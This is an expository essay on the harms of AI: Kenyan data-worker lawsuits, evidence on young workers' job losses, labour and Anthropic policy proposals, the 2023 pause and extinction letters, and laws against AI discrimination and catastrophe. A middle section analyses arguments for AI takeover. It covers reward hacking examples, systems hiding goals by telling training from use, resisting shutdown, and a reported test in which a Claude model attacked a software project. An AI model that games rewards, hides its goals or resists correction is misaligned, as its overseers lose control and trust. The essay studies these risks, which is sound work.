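The main lawsuits concern people who moderated Facebook for Sama. Daniel Motaung sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in May 2022, alleging forced labour and human trafficking. In 2023 about 185 others sued, saying that Sama had dismissed them for trying to organise a union and that a second contractor, Majorel, had then refused to hire them. An Associated Press report in Newsday put their claim at $1.6 billion. The companies deny wrongdoing.

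Meta argued that a Kenyan court could not try it because it was a foreign company and had never employed the moderators. The labour court rejected this argument in April 2023 and the Court of Appeal agreed in September 2024, so the cases can go ahead. In February 2026 the labour court postponed its rulings again. According to Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), the court ordered officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify that April. Another 30 former moderators sued in August.

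Meta's responsibility for a contractor's staff was still in dispute in November 2026. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, called that month for compensation and tighter rules for outsourcing firms. The outcome matters to OpenAI too, because a client that can be held liable for how its contractor treats workers has a financial reason to check what they earn and whether they can see a therapist.

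Kenyan workers have won the right to be heard in court, but they have little power over where the work goes. In April 2026 Sama gave 1,108 employees in Nairobi six days' notice of layoffs, telling them that Meta had ended a contract. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) reports that less than two months earlier, workers had told Swedish newspapers they were labelling intimate footage from Meta's smart glasses. The timing is suspicious, though it does not prove retaliation. Equidem's *Mass layoffs in Kenya raise serious concerns* argues that Meta should have repaired the harms in its supply chain instead of leaving.

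Kenya's government wants to keep such employers. Parliament has considered a bill that could limit the liability of outsourcing firms, and 35 technology workers have challenged it in court. The workers say the president promised in December 2024 to change the law to protect Sama from lawsuits.

Conditions at Sama have improved in some respects. Fairwork (2025), a University of Oxford research project that scores employers, found that Sama paid above the statutory minimum and had added mental illness to its injury policy. But it gave the company 3 points out of 10, down from 5 in 2023, partly because it could not confirm that Sama had kept seven of its earlier promises. Sama offered no permanent contracts, even to workers who had been there several years, and workers described waiting unpaid on the "bench" between contracts. Sama did not recognise any union. Fairwork interviewed only 32 workers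 and did not seek a representative sample, so its report is better evidence of Sama's policies than of how many workers suffer under them.

In August 2025 Sama raised its lowest salary in Kenya to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. In 2021 a junior labeller on the OpenAI project earned about $240, including the bonus for explicit content. Sama says it bases its pay on a standard method for calculating a living wage, but Fairwork found that Sama had left dependants out of its food costs.

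### Evidence on jobs lost to AI

The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from the records of ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used them to compare occupations in which a language model could do much of the work with occupations in which it could do little. It found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16% in the first group relative to the second, after allowing for events that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers had remained stable.

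A revision in August 2026 extended the data to June of that year. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed a fixed set of firms that together employed 3.5 to 5 million people, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based mainly on GPT-4's ratings of individual tasks. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been had it grown at the same rate as in the other three.

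Employment of young people fell mostly because firms hired fewer of them, not because firms let more of them go. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people mainly use it as an aid.

The study's latest headline figure of 19% is not directly comparable with its earlier figures of 13% and 16%, because only the earlier ones adjusted for shocks to firms. By the newer measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer this measure because it involves no modelling choices. They also mention that the firm-adjusted estimates were more sensitive to improvements in their data processing.

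The 19% is a gap in employment between two groups of young workers, so it doesn't mean that a fifth of them lost their jobs to AI. A graduate who becomes a care worker instead of a junior programmer widens the gap without being out of work, because she lowers employment in one group and raises it in the other. Total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the sample was only about 2% lower than in November 2022.

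### Why other studies find little effect

Most studies of the whole workforce find little sign of job losses from AI. Even in the ADP data, total employment rose by about 6%, and employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three 2025 studies, by Chandar, by Gimbel and colleagues, and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag, that also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs.

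Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, reports that McCrory used official American data to compare workers whose tasks people often give to Anthropic's model, Claude, with workers in less exposed jobs. Unemployment had not risen more among the more exposed workers. The national rate was 4.2%, and McCrory did not expect AI to raise it noticeably within a year. He works for a company that sells AI, but his finding is awkward for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years.

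These results can be reconciled because people aged 22 to 25 are a small part of the workforce, so even a sharp drop in their hiring barely changes the average. Unemployment figures by occupation can also miss them, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so graduates who have never worked aren't counted under any occupation. McCrory himself notes that firms have been hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI.

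The gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's sample, which overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. But the surveys include too few young people in each occupation to measure the gap precisely.

Showing that AI caused the gap is harder. Exposed and unexposed jobs were already following somewhat different trends before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks when the researchers control for the education an occupation requires. Firms may have cut back on graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be good at what graduates learn at university, in which case the control removes part of the real effect. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when technology firms and computer jobs are excluded. AI is probably part of the explanation, but nobody has shown how large a part, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not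 present their figures as causal estimates.

### What labour critics demand, and what Amodei proposes

Fairwork wants data workers to have a living wage, warnings about violent material before they accept a job, protection from trauma, contracts at least as long as the project, and the right to bargain collectively. It also wants the companies at the top of the supply chain to write these standards into their agreements with contractors. This could make a large difference, since a contractor that raises wages alone may lose the client to a cheaper competitor.

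Brookings, a Washington think tank, sets out measures for people whose jobs AI may replace, including limits on automation, a right to retraining, a shorter working week and a share in the wealth AI produces. Unions also want the right to negotiate over automation before it happens. Hollywood's screenwriters won a similar right after their 2023 strike, when the studios agreed not to require writers to use AI.

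In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei accepts that lasting job loss may be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and wants policy to slow it and support those affected. He recommends better statistics, training grants, tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs, and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job. For a permanent fall in demand for labour, he suggests a universal basic income financed by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax.

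An accompanying framework from Anthropic (2026) ties the measures to the unemployment rate. Some would start now, including investment accounts for all Americans that could hold shares in AI companies. At about 10% unemployment, the government would expand unemployment insurance and could regulate how fast firms displace workers. For unemployment above historical peaks, the framework lists possible taxes, including levies on AI use, but Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

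| Measure | Who would decide | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Living wage and care for data workers (Fairwork) | Developers and contractors, in negotiation with workers | Developers and contractors |
| Bargaining over automation (unions) | Employers and workers together | Employers, through smaller or later savings |
| Wage insurance, training grants and retention incentives (Amodei) | Government | Taxpayers |
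| Limits on the pace of displacement (Anthropic) | Government, at about 10% unemployment | Employers, through smaller or later savings |
| Basic income (Amodei) | Government | AI companies or investors, through taxes |

Both sets of demands call for sharing the gains, and Anthropic's limits on the pace of displacement resemble the limits on automation that Brookings describes. The two sets differ most on who decides. Neither Amodei nor Anthropic proposes bargaining rights over automation, so under their plans workers would influence the outcome mainly as voters. Neither discusses the people who label training data.

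That might be enough for a worker in California, but a labeller in Nairobi has no vote in the country that would tax the company.

Bargaining works only while employers need workers. If AI became a general substitute for labour, a threat to strike would lose its force, and some writers regard this loss of leverage as a route to permanent disempowerment. Income support would still work, as long as governments chose to keep paying it. People who want both protections therefore have reason to secure bargaining rights early.

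Anthropic's main trigger, the national unemployment rate, also fits the present evidence poorly. A fall in the hiring of 22-year-olds may barely change that rate, so the stronger measures could arrive years after the first people needed them. The framework lists other signals for governments to watch, such as wages and labour force participation, but sets no thresholds for them.

Both sides propose retraining, but it seems unlikely to solve the problem by itself. Anthropic reviewed 56 randomised American studies and found that offering someone a training place raised their chance of employment by two to three percentage points and their earnings by roughly $1,000 a year, at a cost of about $13,000. Brookings has published an argument that employers should finance retraining with the help of tax credits, whereas Anthropic's framework proposes grants.

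### Why safety tests would miss both harms

A safety test examines how a model responds to questions and tasks. If two developers trained identical filters, one with labels from well-paid workers with good therapists and the other with labels from workers paid $1.32 an hour, both filters would get the same score. Exhausted workers might make more mistakes, and a test could detect the mistakes but not their cause. At OpenAI, the labelling was itself safety work, so more of it could have improved the test results while harming more workers.

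Displacement depends on how employers use a model after its release. A test can show that a model can handle customer complaints, but one firm may respond by no longer hiring and another by serving more customers with the same staff. Developers also treat skill at ordinary work as a selling point, so a high score would not normally count as a warning.

Amodei's proposal for compulsory testing by outsiders covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a model only because of these four risks, so it could not block one for putting a million people out of work.

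Finding these harms requires information from workplaces. Anthropic's framework would require AI developers and other firms to report how they deploy AI and what happens to their workforces, which would help track job displacement. For data workers, it requires inspecting the contractor, which currently depends on the contractor's consent. Sama agreed to take part in Fairwork's 2025 assessment but did not allow site visits or a survey of all its staff, so the researchers had to find workers through unions, other contacts and social media.

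## The 2023 letters on a pause and on extinction, and the charge of distraction

Time published its article about the Kenyan labellers in January 2023. By the end of May, much of the public argument about AI was about human extinction. Two short texts contributed a lot to this shift. In March, an open letter asked developers to stop training stronger models for at least six months. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a single sentence that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics on the structural side answered that talk of extinction draws attention and resources away from harms that are already happening. This charge of distraction is partly empirical, and researchers have tested some of it.

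### The argument behind the letters

Neither text explains how people would lose control of AI, but the March letter cites a report that does. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about the years up to 2070. Their core is an argument in four steps:

1. Companies build highly capable systems that make plans and pursue goals.
2. Those goals do not reliably match what the developers intended.
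3. Most goals give a system reasons to gain resources and resist correction.
4. A sufficiently capable system that tries to take power succeeds.

Carlsmith adds that firms will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that permanently losing power to them would be a catastrophe. He put the chance that all six premises would come true by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%. He called the estimate "highly-unstable", but the argument can worry even a doubter, because giving each premise a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, also gives a total of about 5%.

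### Capable systems with the wrong goals

Carlsmith has in mind systems that outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, engineering, military strategy and persuasion. They also model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. He expects firms to build such systems because they would be useful, and thinks the ability to plan may also emerge on its own as systems become more sophisticated.

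Many sceptics in 2023 doubted that such systems were possible any time soon. That doubt is harder to maintain given what models can do in 2026. A more durable objection is that an AI agent may not have goals in the sense the argument requires. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) points out that many versions of the argument treat an agent as something that optimises a goal, and that this may describe real systems badly.

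Carlsmith tried to avoid that assumption. His argument requires only that systems make plans to reach an objective, and developers now sell agents to do this. But an objective that lasts for one afternoon of programming gives a system much less reason to seize power than a permanent one would, so the objection still has some force.

The second step is about training. Developers can't write down everything people care about, so they reward a system for something simpler, and the system may find a way to get the reward without doing the job. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers rewarded for seeing fewer dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Even a sensible reward can teach the wrong goal. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to collect keys for their own sake and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

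Such goals may be hard to detect, because nobody fully understands how these models work internally. A system could also hide them more easily if it could distinguish training from use. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists this ability as a precondition for this kind of danger.

Thorstad accepts that goals go wrong but thinks these examples fall far short of supporting the argument. An AI that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous one would have to care far too little about people losing control of their future, or care so much about something else that it outweighed this concern. He doubts that training will produce such extreme goals in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer quickly, gave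 everyone tumours to test drugs. When Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, it refused on the grounds that the point of curing cancer was to save lives.

This is weak evidence about how a system would act. A system may understand morality without acting on it, and one that sought power would have good reason to give the same reassuring answer. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that a Claude model had attacked a real software project during a test, although the same model, when asked separately, often said that such an attack would be harmful. Thorstad argues more convincingly that no known example of a misdirected goal comes close to the scale the argument requires.

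### Why most goals might favour power

The third step rests on the instrumental convergence thesis, which Häggström also uses. Thorstad's main objection is that people defend a weak version of the thesis and then rely on a strong one. He separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
- Many such agents would therefore seek power.
- They would seek so much that, if they succeeded, humanity would lose its own power for good.

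The argument needs the claim about humanity losing its power, not only the more easily believed claim that power is useful. Thorstad would find money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few humans want to rule the world, and most would find the prospect unappealing. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a similar point about self-preservation, arguing that substantial further assumptions are needed to show that AI systems would resist shutdown with catastrophic results.

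In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put the thesis on a mathematical footing. Their model consists of states, such as positions in a building, each with a reward. One of them is shutdown, which the agent can never leave. As Thorstad presents it, they define the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward for being in the state, and V*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from there if it acts as well as possible. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by how likely each one is. γ, which is between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense means being well placed to get whatever one turns out to want.

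Turner and colleagues proved that states with more options tend to have more power, and that keeping options open tends to be the best choice. "Tend" means that this holds for at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the states as the opposite does. Suppose an agent must end up either shut down or in one of two states in a room. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them and a state in the room gets it in the other four, so the agent usually does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues conjectured that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of everyone else.

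Thorstad replies that the theorem helps to show that an agent would resist shutdown, but the disputed claim is that it would want to disempower humanity. An agent that wants to save the whales also gains by keeping its options open. He also argues that the result depends on how the possible states are defined. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large region, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the agent can move among many harmless activities such as counting sheep but can never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would choose Dreamland. Anyone who replies that a clever agent would see through this trick is no longer relying on the number of states, and so cannot use that number to argue that agents avoid shutdown.

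His last and simplest point is that a real agent gets particular goals from its training, so we can learn little about how it will behave from how it would behave if someone shuffled its rewards.

These objections greatly weaken the theorem as evidence about real systems, but they weaken the thesis less. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the thesis has "at least an element of truth". He agrees that it may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. But he finds that it predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, and those are the agents that people worried about extinction have in mind.

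Thorstad also asks for a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs, one about a wide range of agents. Carlsmith's premise is only that some systems will seek power in some of the situations they meet. If companies run millions of copies of many models, a rare failure could be enough. But the rarer the failures, the larger the effect each would need to have, so the argument depends more on its last step.

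### Whether such a system would succeed

People often support the last step by comparing humans with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on humans because humans are more intelligent. By the same reasoning, the fate of humans would depend on a more intelligent AI. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people design and train AI systems. People can also test these systems, retrain them and switch them off, and every early failure would make people more cautious.

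Carlsmith replies that AI agents, unlike other dangerous technology, could fight back. Contamination from a nuclear accident is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A capable agent with bad goals would work against the people trying to stop it. It could also do so quickly, since neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick two billion times a second.

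*AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, both published in 2025, describe a much faster and more certain catastrophe than Carlsmith does. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, criticises them for relying on an old chain of reasoning in which AI improves itself explosively, becomes superintelligent and turns out to have lethal goals. Carlsmith puts less weight on explosive self-improvement and on a single system taking over, because the failures of many systems could add up. This makes his version harder to refute, but also vaguer about how the catastrophe would happen, which was one of the original complaints from AI ethics. The step from failures to catastrophe also has the least direct evidence, since nobody can safely run the experiment.

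### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked on large-scale risks from technology since 2014, published the March letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include all the key developers. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared, externally audited safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

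The institute also wanted government measures including new regulators, tracking of large amounts of compute, watermarks to identify synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Its reasons came from both framings. It asked whether people should let machines flood them with propaganda and take even the fulfilling jobs, and whether they should risk "loss of control of our civilization". The footnote listing its evidence includes both Carlsmith's report and "Stochastic Parrots".

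The signatories included Russell, Yoshua Bengio (one of the most cited computer scientists), Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The letter eventually received more than 31,000 signatures. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that a few early signatures were false because someone had shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it.

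People criticized the letter for different reasons. Bill Gates did not think that asking one group to pause would solve anything. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt. Margaret Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. The institute suggested using the amount of compute in a training run, which an outsider could check.

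No developer paused, and when the six months ran out, Albergotti (2023) observed in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* that companies had only sped up. Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, complained in its *Six Month Pause Expiry Press Release with Signatories* (2023) that the companies admitted a pause might be needed but were "unable or unwilling to say when or even how" it could happen.

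Governments did more. A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, pointed to President Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on safe AI; and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. It is hard to know how much of this the letter caused. The European Commission had already proposed the AI Act in 2021, but the letter may have hurried it along. A group of European Parliament members wrote their own letter, though they were sceptical of the original's warnings about existential risk.

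### The extinction statement

The May text was a single sentence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and had no footnotes or list of policies. It began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as risks of the same order. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories on the day the statement came out. They included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had recently left Google to warn about AI. Nobody in Meta's leadership had signed.

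The three chief executives had not signed the pause letter, because it asked their companies to pause training more powerful models. The statement asked nothing specific of anyone, so a developer could sign it and start a larger training run the same day. People who agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy could also sign it, because it was vague. Far fewer would have signed if the Center had proposed a law.

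The statement changed how some governments talked. British prime minister Rishi Sunak shared it and said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully". The Center for AI Safety noted in its newsletter that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier, but that a new federal research plan called for work on existential risk.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, expected the distraction charge and answered it the day the extinction letter came out. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms or to attend only to them (CNN (2023)). The Center soon backed two proposals from the AI Now Institute, a research group that takes the structural view. One would make developers liable for the harm their systems cause, and the other would ensure that a human can override an automated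 decision.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply

The pause letter cited a paper by Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major in support of a conclusion they rejected. On 31 March 2023, they responded in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They listed three kinds of harm that the letter ignored: the exploitation of workers and theft of data for the profit of a few companies, a flood of synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

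They traced the letter's priorities to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority of our time, and called it a dangerous ideology. They also objected to the phrase "powerful digital minds", which in their opinion makes people trust chatbots too much and treats a product as though it were responsible for what its makers do.

| | Pause letter | Reply |
|---|---|---|
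| Training stronger models | Stop for at least six months | Regulate companies' choices to protect people's rights and interests |
| Disclosure | Watermarks, outside audits and tracking of compute | Clear labels on synthetic media, and publication of training data and model designs |
| Responsibility for harm | Legal liability | Companies answer for what their products put out |
| Who decides | Developers, outside experts and governments | The people most affected also have a say |

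Both sets of demands include liability and a way to identify synthetic media, and both sides deny that unelected technology leaders should decide. The reply was unfair to say that the letter addressed none of the harms already happening, since the letter mentioned propaganda, job losses and liability. But it contained nothing about bias, the people who label data or the artists whose work developers had used without permission, so someone who cared mainly about those people would have had little reason to sign.

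The bigger difference is over what a pause would achieve. Six months without stronger models would have left every existing chatbot running and every labelling contract in force. Publishing training data would help people find bias or stolen work, but it would do little to stop a system that had learned dangerous goals.

### Four versions of the distraction charge

Gebru and colleagues wrote that it was dangerous to distract ourselves with imagined utopias and apocalypses. Over the following months, many others made the same complaint, but they did not all mean the same thing by it. There were four main versions:

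- Public attention. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, complained in June 2023 that people were using a "ghost story" about AI to "hijack attention".
- Money. Joy Buolamwini argued that October that playing down existing harms "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".
- Legislation. An editorial in *Nature* claimed that talk of AI destroying humanity hinders regulation of the harm AI does now. As *Big bang, low bar* reports in a reply, the editors called "fearmongering narratives" unconstructive.
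- Blame. Gebru and colleagues wrote that accountability "properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders", and that stories about digital minds obscure this.

The charge of distraction often comes with an accusation about motive. *AI and the falling sky* (Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, 2024) argues that technology leaders have a conflict of interest when they lead public debate about the ethics of their own products. The paper is right about the conflict, but that does not settle whether leaders gain more by emphasizing extinction risk or by playing it down. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said in November 2023 that speculative predictions should not crowd out nearer challenges. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, called debates about extinction an absurd use of time. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, we would expect more agreement among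 company leaders.

Jecker and colleagues end by asking people to take existential risk seriously alongside other urgent problems, which is close to what Hendrycks had said.

The charge returned in September 2026, when Altman, Amodei and Musk called for AI development to slow down. In an Intercept article, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) described talk of existential risk as "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She found the timing suspicious because people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and schools were banning AI from classrooms.

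Lennard's examples can also support the opposite conclusion. Opposition to data centres and to AI in schools grew over three years when newspapers were full of warnings about extinction, so the warnings can't have distracted people completely. Lennard could answer that the opposition would have grown faster without them, or that executives repeated the warnings because the opposition was growing. She says one can see whom talk of extinction suits without knowing what the executives really believe.

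Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the charge in a milder form two months later. In *Wharton's Mollick*, an Axios interview by Mills (2026), he said that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse" but that the subject was "stealing all the attention". He wanted more discussion of how to make AI help workers instead of replacing them, and of what it could do for schools and health care. Mollick shows that one can accept the risk and still make the charge, since even a sound warning takes up time on the news.

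### Experiments on public attention

The best test of the distraction charge is by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient one afterwards. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

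Participants in each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

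If the charge were right, people who had read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups, with a P-value in brackets, adjusted for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as a sign that chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
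|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | +0.18 (below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact (1 to 10) | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Six of the seven differences are in the opposite direction to the one the charge implies, though most are too small to distinguish from chance. The exception, and the best evidence for the charge, is a fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall did not appear again in the third experiment, which was larger and had participants rate every statement instead of one picked at random. The published figures imply that a real fall of more than about 0.2 points on any of that experiment's ten-point scales is unlikely.

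The headlines did raise people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Even so, participants in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than an existential catastrophe, and more capable of causing them.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from this study that the distraction charge "simply is not true". That goes too far, because reading five headlines in one afternoon is very different from following the news for three years. People can also rate every risk highly on a questionnaire, while a newspaper has limited space on its front page. The experiments could not show whether editors publish fewer stories about data workers when they publish more about extinction. Hoes herself was more careful,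 saying in a University of Zurich statement that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Google search and Twitter data from 2023 are consistent with the experiments. After that spring's burst of news about extinction, searches for prominent critics such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Whittaker, and for several organisations that work on present harms, mostly held steady or rose. Several of the critics also gained Twitter followers faster than before. In a simple statistical model of the searches, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat more interest in Buolamwini's organisation, the Algorithmic Justice League, and somewhat less in copyright. For most topics there was no clear association. The model can't fully separate the effect of the warnings from the general excitement about ChatGPT, which made people search for everything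 to do with AI.

A later study suggests that talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention long enough to draw much of it away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns based on existential risk have not led to sustained mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect the danger with their own lives. Concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This gives people who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about present harms as well.

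### Money, blame and lawmakers

The 2023 grants of two large American foundations that had long supported work on AI's present harms show no shift of money away from it. In 2021 the Ford Foundation had given Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute $1 million for three years. In August 2023, after both letters, it gave another $1.1 million for two years, about two-thirds more per year. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $110,000 to about $440,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation also gave money to the League that year. In November ten philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

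These figures make a collapse in funding very unlikely, but they can't show what would have happened without the letters. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, and those with a long interest in civil rights are the least likely to change their minds because of a statement about extinction. The figures also leave out government research budgets and what developers spend on their own staff. The charge is more plausible for donors who want to do the most good with a fixed sum. Jecker and colleagues note that William MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that his view favours moving resources from present problems, such as global poverty, towards preventing extinction.

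The blame version of the charge has not been tested. Hoes and Gilardi asked people what AI might do and how bad it would be, but not whom they would hold responsible. An experiment could describe the same accident either as something an AI system did or as the result of a company's decisions, then ask who should pay. Judging by the texts, this version of the charge fits the May statement better than the letter Gebru and colleagues were answering. The statement mentioned extinction "from AI" without naming a company, and the heads of three of the companies signed it, whereas the letter was addressed to the laboratories and accused them of an "out-of-control race".

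Distraction would matter most among lawmakers and ministers, whose time is limited. The evidence from 2023 is mixed. Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and elections. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four discussions about risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The government said that national processes and existing international ones were better suited to bias and job losses. That may be true, but it doesn't rule out distraction, because a distracted government would give the same explanation.

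None of this shows what the same lawmakers would have done without the letters. A proper test might compare hearings, bills and the work of officials before and after the spring of 2023, or send different briefings to legislators' offices and see which lead to a meeting. Neither Hoes and Gilardi nor Trippenbach and colleagues studied lawmakers, so Buolamwini's claim about legislative attention is still open.

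## Laws against discrimination and laws against catastrophe

Since 2023, lawmakers have written both framings into law. Colorado passed a law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws against catastrophes involving frontier models, and the European Union's AI Act contains rules of both kinds. In the American states, both kinds of law began as duties to prevent harm and became mainly duties to disclose information. The rules on discrimination are also taking effect later. California's catastrophe law has been in force since January 2026, but Colorado repealed its discrimination act before it took effect, and the EU has postponed its rules for hiring software to December 2027.

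### Colorado's 2024 act and its replacement

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, defined as those that make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one. A consequential decision was one that affected whether, or on what terms, somebody got education, a job, a loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal help or an essential government service. The bill therefore classified systems by their use rather than their capability, so a simple scoring program could be high-risk, while even the most capable model was not if people used it only to write poems.

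The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The word "impact" extends the definition to a program that does not use an applicant's sex but still rejects far more women than men.

Developers, and the businesses that used their systems, had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. Under this standard, the usual one in negligence law, a company is liable only for bad outcomes it failed to take sensible precautions against. Developers had to tell their customers how they had tested for discrimination. Employers had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of their systems every year, HR Dive reported.

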